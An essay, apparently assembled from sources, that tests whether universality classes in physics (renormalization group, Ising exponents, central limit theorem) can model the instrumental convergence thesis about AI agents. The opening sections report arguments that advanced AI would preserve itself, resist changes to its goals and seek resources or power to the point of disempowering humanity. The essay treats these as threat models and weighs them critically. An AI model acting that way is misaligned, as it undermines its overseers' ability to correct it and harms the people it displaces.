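# Universality classes as a model for instrumental convergence

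## What are universality and instrumental convergence, and why compare them?

In physics, universality means that systems with different small-scale details share a large-scale behaviour. The usual example is a fluid and a magnet. When the right amount of water is heated in a sealed vessel, the difference between liquid and vapour shrinks and disappears at the critical point, much as a heated magnet's magnetization shrinks and disappears at the Curie point. Both follow the same power laws, even though water consists of molecules that collide and attract one another, a magnet consists of tiny atomic magnets in a crystal, and nothing obvious in the forces at work suggests that the two should match.

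Instrumental convergence is a thesis about agents, especially artificial ones. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final goal. According to the thesis, a wide range of final goals give agents reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, surviving and keeping options open. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants to cure a disease would do much the same things along the way. If the likeness to universality in physics is more than verbal, physicists already know a good deal about when such a claim holds and when it fails.

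### What fluids and magnets share

Let $t=(T-T_c)/T_c$ be the distance of the temperature $T$ from its critical value $T_c$, as a fraction of $T_c$. Just below the critical point, the densities of liquid and vapour differ by

$$\rho_{\text{liquid}}-\rho_{\text{vapour}}\approx A\,(-t)^{\beta},$$

and the magnetization of the magnet obeys the same formula with another constant in place of $A$. The number $\beta$ is a critical exponent. In words, a critical exponent measures how fast a quantity grows or vanishes near a continuous phase transition, a change of state in which the magnetization (say) fades to zero without a jump. For the fluid and the magnet alike $\beta$ is about 0.33. A temperature eight times closer to the critical one therefore means roughly half the density difference, or half the magnetization.

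Universality does not explain the values of the constant $A$ or the critical temperature, which is 31 °C for carbon dioxide and 374 °C for water. Magnets share the fluids' exponents if their atomic moments can point only up or down along one axis. If the moments can turn freely, the exponents are slightly different. Physicists believe, but have not proved in general, that the exponents of a magnet in equilibrium depend only on the number of spatial dimensions, the range of the interaction and the number of directions open to the moments. *Theorem or Pattern?*, an essay that uses the fluid and the magnet as a case of convergence in science, summarizes the properties that matter as symmetry and dimension.

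Systems that agree in these few respects form a universality class. *Universality*, a page from the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), traces the term to the discovery that many systems shared a behaviour, but that there was more than one such shared behaviour. The exponent then came to identify the class. Percolation, the growth of connected clusters in a randomly filled lattice, has a different exponent from the simplest model of a magnet. In two dimensions, the exponent for the correlation length, the distance over which parts of a system influence one another, is 4/3 for percolation and 1 for the magnet.

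These numbers are precise enough to reveal small disagreements between theory and experiment. An experiment on a space shuttle, where weightlessness keeps pressure differences small, measured the heat-capacity exponent of helium at its superfluid transition as −0.0127. The most precise calculations disagree in the third decimal place, and nobody has explained why. Physicists can explain why universality exists, using the renormalization group, a method of repeatedly coarse-graining and rescaling a system and tracking how its parameters change. Most of the parameters that distinguish water from a magnet shrink towards zero as these steps are repeated.

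### The thesis about agents

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. The paper, published in conference proceedings in 2008, describes "drives" that he expects in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expects such systems to model and improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. He also expects them to come to represent their goals as utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. Almost all of them will protect these functions from modification, though he discusses some exceptional systems that would want to change their own.

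The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends two theses in *The superintelligent will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals because they ...".

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Instrumental Convergence*, illustrates the point with a machine of unknown purpose. A traveller lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes, with superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. The traveller doesn't know what the structure is for, but the cables suggest that some intelligence built it, because a great many projects need energy and a superconductor looks like an efficient way to move it. Diamonds and paperclips have almost nothing in common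 as products, but the best way to power a diamond factory is probably also the best way to power a paperclip factory.

*Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives a rough definition. A set of policies $X$, where a policy is a complete plan of action, is instrumentally convergent if the best policy anyone could find lies in $X$ for at least 90% of utility functions. The utility functions counted are those that can be written as programs of 20 to 1,000 bits and that a realistic computer could work with. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, as the article notes, and people judge by intuition whether $X$ meets it, since nobody has done the count.

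Under this definition, $X$ must be more than useful to be convergent: most goals must have no better option outside $X$. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is more useful to a traveller than no ticket, but it isn't the best option if somebody else sells one for $400. Resources are the central example, and Arbital quotes Omohundro's reason: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." The claim of convergence is fairly safe for a category as broad as "acquire resources", but not for "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", because some other method may well be better. Broader categories therefore make convergence easier to defend, but they also make the prediction less specific.

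### Three claims under one name

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) identifies two claims in Bostrom's fuller statement of the thesis, the second inferred from the first. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Many later writers state only Goal Realization and assume that Goal Pursuit follows. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

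He then adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents will pursue these means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence needs this claim, which is by far the hardest to establish. Most people want a salary, for example, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world.

Universality in physics describes what systems do, so a universality reading of instrumental convergence is primarily a reading of Goal Pursuit, with Goal Realization as a premise. The physics might supply the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit by showing that differences between agents' final goals stop affecting their choice of means. On this reading, Thorstad's scruples are part of his final goal, and in the bank example they still affect his choice.

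A universality argument cannot establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because how far an agent goes depends on how much weight it gives to whatever stands in the way. Thorstad describes two kinds of agent that might go as far as disempowering humans: one that gives far too little weight to that loss, and one that values something else so highly that it outweighs the loss. Both descriptions concern the content of the final goal, which a universality argument leaves out. Physics has a similar limit, since fluids with the same critical exponents can have different critical temperatures. Even a sound universality argument about agents could establish that they all seek resources without establishing how much they seek.

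### Goals as microscopic details

Nobody appears to have published work that formally identifies instrumental convergence with universality, though similar terms are in use. Omohundro writes of "universal drives", in the everyday sense of drives that every sufficiently advanced system would have. Researchers who study neural networks have a "universality hypothesis", but it concerns the models of the world that different networks learn, not the goals of agents.

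*Instrumental convergence without agency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closer and calls instrumental convergence a "coarse projection". The essay starts from what any system needs to last, which is a stored recipe, a supply of resources, and upkeep of whatever part does the maintenance. A yes-or-no check for these gives the same result for a bacterium as for an advanced AI. The essay uses constructor theory, an attempt by David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto to restate physics in terms of which tasks are possible. This approach involves no rescaling and no fixed point, and it compares systems that are built differently, whereas instrumental convergence concerns systems with different goals. The essay also omits the full mathematics and says that its argument may be wrong.

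Another argument among alignment researchers resembles universality more closely. A computer's output depends on whether each transistor is on or off and hardly at all on the exact voltage, so an agent whose goals lie far from the transistor has reason to control only the on-off state. Similarly, what an agent can do in the distant future may depend mostly on the resources it holds, and little on the rest of what it does today. Agents with quite different distant goals would then compete to control the same few quantities. No theorem supports this intuition, but it gives a reason why details might stop mattering.

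The correspondence in the table is therefore a reconstruction from two separate literatures.

| Physics | Agents |
|---|---|
| Microscopic details, such as molecules and forces | Final goals |
| Macroscopic behaviour, such as the critical exponents | Instrumental behaviour, such as gathering resources |
| Universality class | The agents whose different goals lead to the same instrumental behaviour |
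| Coarse-graining | Grouping many detailed plans under one heading |
| Approach to the critical point | Nothing settled; a longer horizon or greater capability might serve |

Bostrom's two theses fit the top rows of the table fairly well. Orthogonality supplies the variety of details, because if intelligence forced all agents towards one final goal, their shared behaviour would need no special explanation. The lower rows fit less well. An experimenter can bring a fluid closer to the shared behaviour by moving its temperature towards the critical one, but the instrumental convergence thesis includes no quantity whose growth makes goals matter less. According to Arbital, two strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem in the same way, because weak engines have quirks. But the engines all play for checkmate, so greater strength removes only a difference in skill.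 It is an open question whether it would also remove the effects of a difference in goals.

The grouping of plans needs care too. Morita, in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, points out that the ideal gas law also holds for microscopically different systems, but argues that its simplicity is presupposed by strong idealizations in the model of the gas. In critical phenomena, the renormalization group instead recovers simplicity from a model that still contains the complications. An argument for instrumental convergence could likewise presuppose simplicity or recover it. If a theorist describes every agent as a perfect maximizer and sorts its plans into "acquires resources" and "does not", the agents may agree only because the description excludes any other result.

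### What the comparison would buy

If the correspondence held, we could make predictions about an agent without knowing its goal. Physicists routinely compute the exponents of the simplest model in a class, a lattice of magnetic moments that point up or down, and apply them to water. An engineer could likewise study a toy agent with a trivial goal to learn something about a machine whose goals nobody has identified. Thorstad, who doubts much else in the case for AI risk, grants that misaligned goals may be hard to detect in complex systems, so a forecast that didn't require knowing them would be useful.

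It would have a price, which Bayes' rule makes plain. Let $X$ be the instrumental behaviour and $Y$ the final goal. Then

$$P(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}.$$

If every goal makes $X$ equally likely, then $P(X\mid Y)=P(X)$ and the right-hand side reduces to $P(Y)$, so an observer who sees $X$ learns nothing about $Y$. Yudkowsky's traveller can infer that somebody built the cables, but not whether they power a car factory or a computer. Similarly, an evaluator who watched an AI system gather resources could not infer from that alone what the resources were for.

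The usefulness of the forecast is also disputed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines convergence through the choices of a randomly generated agent, with grades from "at least as likely" to choose the favoured option to "almost certain" to choose it. A universality claim on the physicists' model would need something like the top grade. The paper finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but concludes that it may have limited predictive utility without knowledge of the agent's final goals. If a forecaster must learn the goal before saying which option carries more power, the comparison loses its main attraction.

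## How does the renormalization group show that microscopic details do not matter?

The central limit theorem is the easiest example of how microscopic details stop mattering. If many independent random variables share one distribution with a finite variance, then their sum, minus its mean and divided by the square root of the number of variables, approximately follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), whatever the original distribution was. The renormalization group derivation repeatedly doubles the number of variables, which makes it possible to see which properties of the original distribution survive and how fast the others fade. The same reasoning applies to magnets, though the mathematics is harder.

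### Adding random variables two at a time

Take two independent copies of a random variable, add them, and divide by $\sqrt2$. Then do the same with two independent copies of the result, and so on. The addition is the coarse-graining, because the sum keeps no record of the two values that went into it. The division is the rescaling, which stops the spread from growing. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, writes the step as a map from one probability density to the next:

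$$p_{k+1}(x)=\sqrt2\int p_k(\sqrt2\,x-y)\,p_k(y)\,dy.$$

Cumulants make the effect of this map easy to follow. They are a sequence of numbers that describe a distribution: the first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are compared with those of a bell curve. When independent variables add, their cumulants add too, and dividing a variable by $\sqrt2$ divides its $n$-th cumulant by $2^{n/2}$. One step therefore doubles the $n$-th cumulant $\kappa_n$ and then divides it by $2^{n/2}$:

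$$\kappa_n\;\to\;2^{\,1-n/2}\,\kappa_n.$$

The mean grows by a factor of 1.41 at each step and the variance stays the same. Skewness, which is the third cumulant in units of the standard deviation, shrinks by a factor of 0.71, and the fourth cumulant halves. After ten steps, which combine 1,024 variables, skewness has fallen to 1/32 of its original value and the fourth cumulant to 1/1,024.

Suppose one variable is the waiting time for an event that occurs at random, and another is equally likely to take any value in an interval. When both are scaled to variance 1, the waiting time has skewness 2 and fourth cumulant 6, while the other variable has skewness 0 and fourth cumulant −1.2. After ten renormalization steps, the skewness and fourth cumulant are about 0.06 and 0.006 for the waiting time, and 0 and −0.001 for the other variable. Both distributions are now close to the same bell curve,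 although they started with very different shapes.

This example illustrates most of the vocabulary of the renormalization group. The sequence of distributions is a flow. The bell curve with mean zero is a fixed point, because its cumulants beyond the second are all zero and the step doesn't change its variance. The distributions that flow to it form its basin of attraction. Skewness and all the higher cumulants are irrelevant parameters, because they shrink towards zero. The variance is marginal, because it neither grows nor shrinks, so there is a separate fixed point for every variance. The mean is relevant, because it grows. A mean of 0.01 becomes 0.32 after ten steps and about 10 after twenty, which is why one has to subtract the mean first.

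Jona-Lasinio also derives these factors by a method that works for harder problems. He starts with a distribution that differs slightly from the bell curve, keeps only the terms proportional to the difference, and finds the differences that the map only multiplies by a number. These numbers are the eigenvalues of the linearized map, and they again equal $2^{1-k/2}$ for $k=0,1,2,\dots$ Differences with $k>2$ shrink to zero as the map is repeated. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) points out that they also determine how quickly the sums approach the bell curve. *Renormalization Group on Wiener Space* (2026) extends the calculation from single numbers to random paths, with Brownian motion in place of the bell curve, and finds the same division into unstable, marginal and stable directions.

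### Where the bell curve's basin ends

The theorem requires a finite variance, which some distributions lack. The Cauchy distribution, $p(x)=1/[\pi(1+x^2)]$, looks like a bell curve in the middle, but its tails fall off only as $1/x^2$. *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (Amir, 2019) shows that a sum of $N$ such variables is again a Cauchy variable, $N$ times as wide. The average of a million Cauchy measurements is therefore exactly as uncertain as a single one.

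The Cauchy distribution keeps spreading if one divides the sum by $\sqrt2$ at each step, but it is a fixed point if one divides by 2. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (2010) shows that different scaling factors lead to different fixed points, called the Lévy stable laws. When the tails fall off as $1/x^{1+\mu}$ with $\mu$ between 0 and 2, a suitably centred sum of $N$ variables grows as $N^{1/\mu}$ rather than $N^{1/2}$. For $\mu$ below 1, a few rare, huge terms dominate the sum however many terms there are.

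Universality still holds here, but in a weaker form. According to Amir, the limiting distribution depends only on the tails of the original one, specifically how fast they fall and how they balance between left and right. But one now has to know which basin a distribution is in, which can be hard to determine because the power law may set in only at values so large that a sample contains hardly any of them. Two distributions can therefore look nearly identical in the observed data and still flow to different fixed points.

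### Blocks of spins

The theorem also assumes independent variables, whereas the atoms in a magnet influence one another. The Ising model is the lattice of up-or-down moments that physicists use as the simplest magnet. Each moment is a spin $s_i$ of +1 or −1, and each arrangement has the energy

$$E=-J\sum_{\langle ij\rangle}s_i s_j-H\sum_i s_i,$$

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs and $H$ is an external magnetic field. With $J$ positive, neighbours that agree have lower energy. The model also describes a crude fluid, as Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, explain. Read +1 as "a molecule is here" and −1 as "this site is empty", and the same formula gives the energy of a gas on a lattice, with the chemical potential (the energy cost of adding a molecule) in the role of the field.

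The physicist Leo Kadanoff suggested that, near the critical point, a whole block of spins behaves much like one large spin. Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a method of calculation. One version of it goes as follows:

1. Divide the lattice into blocks that are $b$ spins long on each side, and replace each block by a single spin, for instance by majority vote.
2. Shrink all lengths by a factor of $b$, so that the new lattice has the same spacing as the old one.
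3. Find the couplings that would make the new spins behave, statistically, as the blocks did.
4. Repeat.

For a one-dimensional chain without a field, a variant of this procedure is exact. It keeps every second spin and sums over the possible values of the spins in between. With $K=J/T$, where $T$ is the temperature in units of energy, the remaining spins form a new chain whose coupling $K'$ satisfies $\tanh K'=(\tanh K)^2$. Starting from $K=1$, the coupling falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013 in successive steps. It flows to zero from any finite starting value, so on large scales the chain consists of independent spins and has no phase transition above absolute zero.

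In three dimensions, blocks influence other blocks that are not their neighbours, and groups of four or more blocks interact jointly, so one has to follow many couplings and, in practice, drop most of them. The flow also no longer ends at a single fixed point. Without a field, a magnet above its critical temperature flows towards independent spins, one below it flows towards complete alignment, and one exactly at it flows to a third fixed point. Each step divides the correlation length, counted in lattice spacings, by $b$. At a fixed point that length must stay the same, so it can only be zero or infinite. At the third fixed point it is infinite, and the magnet looks statistically the same at every scale.

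Near this fixed point the procedure is the same as it was near the bell curve. Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, sets it out for a list of couplings $K_a$ with fixed-point values $K_a^*$:

$$K_a'-K_a^*\approx\sum_c T_{ac}\,(K_c-K_c^*).$$

Physicists write the eigenvalues of the matrix $T$ as $b^{y_i}$. Each eigenvalue has a corresponding combination of couplings $u_i$, which one renormalization step multiplies by that eigenvalue, so $u_i'=b^{y_i}u_i$. The combination is relevant if $y_i$ is positive, irrelevant if $y_i$ is negative and marginal if $y_i$ is zero.

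In *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions*, Blöte, Luijten and Heringa (1995) measured these numbers in computer simulations and found $y_t=1.587$ for temperature, $y_h=2.4815$ for the magnetic field and $y_i=-0.82$ for the leading irrelevant combination. So each time the block length doubles, the distance from the critical temperature grows by a factor of 3.0 and the field by 5.6, while the leading irrelevant combination shrinks by a factor of 0.57. One calculation that Pelissetto and Vicari cite implies a factor of about 0.31 for the next irrelevant combination.

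The critical exponents follow from these numbers. Let $\xi(t)$ be the correlation length at a distance $t$ from the critical temperature. A step divides the correlation length by $b$ and multiplies $t$ by $b^{y_t}$, so

$$\xi(t)=b\,\xi(b^{y_t}t).$$

A power law $\xi\propto|t|^{-\nu}$ satisfies this equation only if $\nu=1/y_t$, which gives 0.630. Similar arguments give $\beta=(3-y_h)/y_t=0.327$ for the magnetization and $\alpha=2-3/y_t=0.110$ for the heat capacity. The original couplings of the magnet do not appear in these formulas. The eigenvalues depend only on the map and its fixed point, so they are the same for every system that flows to that fixed point.

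### Predicted and measured exponents

The most precise values come from another method, the conformal bootstrap, which works out which exponents are consistent with the symmetries of a system that looks the same at every scale, instead of following blocks. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to obtain $\nu=0.62997097$, with an uncertainty of 12 in the last two digits, and $\eta=0.036297612$. The exponent $\eta$ describes how correlations fade with distance at the critical point. These two values also determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$, through $\alpha=2-3\nu$ and $\beta=\nu(1+\eta)/2$. The measurements in the table, all on liquid–vapour transitions, come from a compilation in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems*.

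| Exponent | Ising model in 3D | Measured in fluids | Mean-field theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ (heat capacity) | 0.110 | 0.1075 ± 0.0054; 0.1084 ± 0.0023; 0.111 ± 0.001 | 0 |
| $\beta$ (density difference) | 0.326 | 0.324 ± 0.002; 0.341 ± 0.002 | 0.5 |
| $\eta$ (correlations at the critical point) | 0.036 | 0.042 ± 0.006 | 0 |

Mean-field theory, the older approach, replaces each spin's neighbours with their average and so ignores fluctuations. It also predicts that fluids and magnets share their exponents, but it gets the values wrong. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, reproduces a 1945 graph in which Edward Guggenheim plotted the liquid and vapour densities of eight fluids, each in units of its own critical values. All eight fell on one curve. Mean-field theory and the renormalization group both predict this agreement, so it could not decide between them,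 but the shape of the curve counted against mean-field theory.

The table's value of 0.341 for $\beta$ also appears to conflict with the Ising model, since it differs from the prediction by seven times its stated uncertainty. Such experiments are difficult partly because gravity compresses the fluid at the bottom of the vessel. According to *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity*, in a sample of xenon only 1 mm high this distorts the results within about one part in 10,000 of the critical temperature. Experimenters then have to work further from the critical temperature, where they measure "effective" exponents that still contain the effects of irrelevant parameters.

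*Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) argues for the minority view that fluids belong to their own universality class, with $\alpha=1/8$, and not to the Ising class. It cites a measurement of 0.124 ± 0.006 in a mixture of nitrobenzene and dodecane, which is closer to 1/8 than to the Ising value of 0.110. But 1/8 differs from two of the liquid–vapour values in the table by seven and fourteen times their stated uncertainties. Even if those uncertainties are too small, the evidence favours the Ising class.

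The theory also has a gap. The central limit theorem has been proved, but nobody has rigorously derived the exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model from its energy formula. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) notes that even an exact answer from the bootstrap would leave open whether the lattice model converges to the theory the bootstrap describes.

### What decides the class

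Dimension, symmetry and the range of the forces each change the exponents. The exponent $\beta$ is 1/8 for the Ising model in two dimensions and 0.326 in three. Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions*, calculated exponents for fractional dimensions between three and four, which no material has. As the dimension approaches four, the exponents approach their mean-field values. Long-range forces also move the exponents toward these values, and if every spin acts equally on every other, mean-field theory gives the right exponents in any dimension.

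Water and superfluid helium belong to different universality classes because their symmetries differ. The density of water is a single number, whereas the quantity that orders in helium has two components. *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (2019) gives a measured $\nu$ of 0.6709 for helium, against 0.630 for the Ising class, which includes water. Earlier measurements were too imprecise to show the difference. Batterman reproduces values of $\beta$ published in 1971, which were 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, 0.359 for superfluid helium and 0.315 for the Ising model. He puts all of these systems in one class because the values agree within experimental error, which shows how rough measurements can make a universality class look larger than it is.

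Franklin gives a formula that shows how little information enters. For short-range forces, $n$ components and $d$ dimensions, the first term of the heat-capacity exponent is

$$\alpha\approx\frac{4-n}{2(n+8)}\,(4-d).$$

For the three-dimensional Ising model ($n=1$, $d=3$) this gives 1/6, a poor approximation to 0.110. Adding more terms improves the approximation, and those terms also contain only $n$ and $d$.

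It is less obvious why the chemistry of the molecules should drop out. Physicists write the energy as a series in powers of $\varphi$, the local average of the spins (or, in a fluid, the local deviation of the density). The details of the material determine the coefficients, of which there are infinitely many. Franklin quotes a criterion by which the term in $\varphi^p$ is relevant if

$$p-\frac{d(p-2)}{2}>0.$$

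In three dimensions the left-hand side is 2 for $p=2$, 1 for $p=4$, 0 for $p=6$ and −1 for $p=8$, and it keeps falling as $p$ increases. Symmetry between up and down excludes the odd powers. Nearly all the coefficients are therefore irrelevant, and changing them cannot alter the exponents. This count applies near the Gaussian fixed point, where fluctuations don't interact. At the Ising fixed point the $\varphi^4$ term has a fixed strength, and any small departure from that strength also shrinks. Temperature is then the only relevant parameter, as long as no field breaks the symmetry.

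Blöte and colleagues tested this by simulating three versions of the Ising model with different microscopic details. The first was the standard model, in which only nearest neighbours interact. The second added a coupling between third-nearest neighbours, 0.4 times as strong as the one between nearest neighbours. The third allowed each spin to be 0 as well as the usual +1 or −1. The critical value of the nearest-neighbour coupling was 0.2217 in the first model and about 0.128 in the second, but the critical exponents of all three agreed within statistical error.

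Such tests compare models in which every detail is known. For real water, nobody has written down all the couplings and followed them to the fixed point, so philosophers disagree about how much the method explains.

### Why critical points need tuning

Irrelevant parameters shrink under repeated coarse-graining without any tuning, but the experimenter has to set the relevant ones. For example, if a magnet is 1% away from its critical temperature, that distance grows threefold with every doubling of the block length. After four doublings it is about 80%, and the magnet is far from the fixed point. Critical behaviour is therefore visible only on scales up to about 16 atomic spacings. To see it on larger scales, the experimenter must bring the temperature closer to the critical value.

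A fluid needs two such adjustments, temperature and pressure, so water has a single critical point in the temperature-pressure plane. A magnet in zero field needs only a temperature adjustment, because the symmetry between up and down sets the other relevant parameter to zero. Helium also needs only one adjustment, so it becomes superfluid along a line of temperatures and pressures. *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* attributes this to a symmetry that helium has exactly, even at the microscopic level.

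Stable phases need no tuning at all. Jona-Lasinio illustrates the difference with a hierarchical model, in which spins form pairs, pairs form pairs of pairs, and so on, and at every level a block has lower energy when its spins add up to a large total. A constant $c$ between 1 and 2 sets the strength of the higher levels. Suppose that $c$ is 1.5 and that each spin, taken alone, follows a bell curve with variance 1. As the blocks grow, the variance of their sums, rescaled by $\sqrt2$ at each step as before, approaches

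$$\frac{1}{1-6K},$$

where $K$ is now the inverse temperature. At $K=1/12$ the variance is 2 and at $K=0.15$ it is 10. The spins influence one another, yet the central limit theorem still holds for every $K$ below 1/6, and the interaction affects only the width of the bell curve. At $K=1/6$ the variance becomes infinite. A limit then exists only if one divides by 1.63 instead of 1.41 at each step, and for values of $c$ below about 1.41 the stable limit is no longer a bell curve.

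Nobody tunes the goals or circumstances of AI systems to a critical value, and the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold for a wide range of both. The critical point of a fluid is therefore the wrong model for instrumental convergence, unless someone can identify a process that does the tuning. A stable phase or the central limit theorem is a better model, because a broad range of starting points leads to the same behaviour without tuning.

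### How fast the details fade

The calculations so far concern the limit of infinitely many steps, whereas real systems are finite. At the critical point, a quantity $S$ in a sample of length $L$ behaves as

$$S(L)=a\,L^{x}\left(1+c_1L^{-\omega}+\dots\right),$$

where $x$ is a ratio of critical exponents and $\omega=-y_i$, or about 0.82. The second term in the brackets is what remains of the microscopic details. Its rate of decay is universal, but its size $c_1$ is not. Blöte and colleagues found that $c_1$ depends strongly on the details they had changed, and that it is very small in the model with a third spin value. Pelissetto and Vicari describe how physicists look for such "improved" models, because a small correction makes the exponents easier to measure. They also note that fluids have additional corrections that magnets lack, since nothing in a fluid corresponds exactly to the symmetry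 between up and down. Even within one class, then, a finite sample shows what it is made of.

The rate at which microscopic details fade makes a great practical difference. In the central limit theorem, skewness falls as $N^{-1/2}$, so reducing it tenfold requires 100 times as many variables. In the three-dimensional Ising model, reducing the leading correction tenfold requires a sample 17 times as long in each dimension, with more than 4,000 times as many spins.

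Agents are finite too. An agent's horizon, the length of time over which it plans or counts results, might play the role that size plays for a sample. If so, final goals would still affect the agent's choices at any actual horizon, and the effect would shrink at some definite rate as the horizon grew. A theorist who claims universality for agents should be able to calculate that rate. Without it, nobody can tell whether an agent that plans a week or a decade ahead is close to the limit where final goals no longer affect its choices.

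## Does irrelevant detail or a shared feature explain universal behaviour?

Philosophers largely agree about what the renormalization group calculates, but disagree about which part of the calculation explains why fluids and magnets behave alike. Robert Batterman thinks the explanation lies in showing that the differences between the systems don't matter. Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger think it lies in something the systems have in common. The two views lead to different forecasts about agents once the environment changes.

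Batterman starts from an ambiguity in the word "why". Someone who asks why a strut buckled may want the history of that strut, including its load and the flaw where it gave way, or may want to know why struts in general buckle at a critical load. Even a thousand such histories wouldn't answer the general question, because they don't show which details could have been different without changing the result.

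Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, apply this thought to models that look nothing like the things they stand for. Their main example is a computer model called a lattice gas automaton, which McKenna (2021) describes in a defence of their account, *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*. Particles hop between the points of a hexagonal lattice according to simple rules. Averaging over many points gives a local density and momentum, which behave much like those of a real fluid. In a pipe, for example, they reproduce the parabolic velocity profile of smooth flow. Water doesn't consist of particles on a hexagonal lattice, so it is puzzling that anyone can learn about water from the model.

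On most philosophical accounts, a model explains because it accurately represents something in its target, such as the causes at work. Batterman and Rice call these "common features accounts" and reject them. They argue that a fluid model explains because the renormalization group shows that it belongs to the same universality class as real fluids. The calculation removes the details in which they differ and leaves locality, conservation and symmetry. Listing those features would not explain why fluid flow requires them, why everything else is irrelevant, or why such different systems share them.

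### Lange's objections and McKenna's replies

Lange (2015) objects in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* that this account loses the direction of explanation. If the lattice gas explains water because both belong to one class, then water should explain the lattice gas equally well, but no scientist explains a simple model by pointing to a messy real system. He also argues that the account may itself rely on a shared feature, the kind of explanation it opposes, since all members of a class flow to the same fixed point. Finally, he argues that an explanation need not account for its own premises. For example, a symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

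McKenna replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They want to explain a pattern, and the lattice gas and the water are both instances of it. Neither explains the other, so the question of which explains which doesn't arise. The reply works, but it conflicts with Batterman and Rice's claim that the models themselves are explanatory. On McKenna's reading, the model explains nothing until the renormalization group calculation has explained the pattern.

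He uses the same distinction to defend their three questions. Without answers, the likeness between the lattice gas and water might be a mathematical coincidence, and an engineer wouldn't know how far to trust it. That is a good reason to want the answers before relying on a model, but a weaker reason to reject Lange's example, in which a symmetry of the fluid explains the fluid's behaviour without any model.

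McKenna uses a definition to answer the charge that Batterman and Rice's account collapses into a common features account. As Batterman and Rice use the term, a common features account gives a single answer to the questions of how accurate a model must be to explain and what makes it explanatory. A shared fixed point may help to answer the second question, but it sets no standard of accuracy, so their account is not of that kind. This reply keeps the definition intact but grants that a shared property may be part of the explanation, which is most of Lange's point. Reutlinger likewise argues that renormalization group explanations work by identifying properties that very different systems have in common. Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues that the renormalization group cannot answer the three questions by itself.

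### Which agreement needs explaining

Philosophers disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Franklin distinguishes three, which he calls specific, common and abstract. The table gives his questions and answers for physics, along with a counterpart for agents that is not his.

| Question | Answer in physics | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Specific: why does each system behave as it does? | Derive the exponents of each system separately | One agent wants money for wire, another wants it for a laboratory |
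| Common: why do these systems agree? | Find a shared feature that suffices, or show that the differences are irrelevant | Find what makes money useful to both agents |
| Abstract: why is agreement to be expected in general? | Show that flows converge in a space of possible systems | Show that most possible goals favour the same means |

Franklin illustrates the gap between specific and common explanations with a traveller who finds that the youngest child in every house she visits sleeps with the head lower than the feet. One family says this will make the child grow taller, another that blood flowing to the head will make the child cleverer, and a third that it keeps the head cool. Even if each family has given its true reason, the traveller will still want to know why they all have the same custom. Similarly, informal arguments for instrumental convergence often list goals and explain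 why resources are useful for each, but leave it unclear whether this shared pattern has a common source.

Batterman's explanation is of the abstract kind, and Franklin argues that convergence in a space of possible systems explains nothing about water until someone connects that space to water. He thinks replacing blocks of spins fails here, because physicists using this method follow one representative model for each class and assume that the other members behave the same way. Writing the energy as a series in the local average works better, because the formula is general enough to represent the whole class, and the differences between members appear as terms that shrink. Physicists can't write down those terms for a real substance, but they have theoretical grounds to think the terms are irrelevant, and Franklin still considers the explanation adequate.

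*Taking Reductionism to the Limit* (Saatsi and Reutlinger, 2017) shifts the question from why different systems share exponents to which features the exponents depend on. Mean-field theory already predicted shared exponents, but it treated too many features as irrelevant. It gave the same exponents in two dimensions as in three, which experiments and exact solutions contradicted. The renormalization group showed which features do matter. According to Saatsi and Reutlinger, it explains by supporting counterfactual claims, such as that a system would have belonged to another class if it had a different dimension, a different symmetry or a sufficiently different range of interaction.

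This account supports the shared-feature explanation, but the relevant features may not be obvious. Saatsi and Reutlinger describe a three-dimensional magnet made of flat slabs, where spins in different slabs do not interact. The theory treats this magnet as two-dimensional because the relevant dimension depends on which spins interact.

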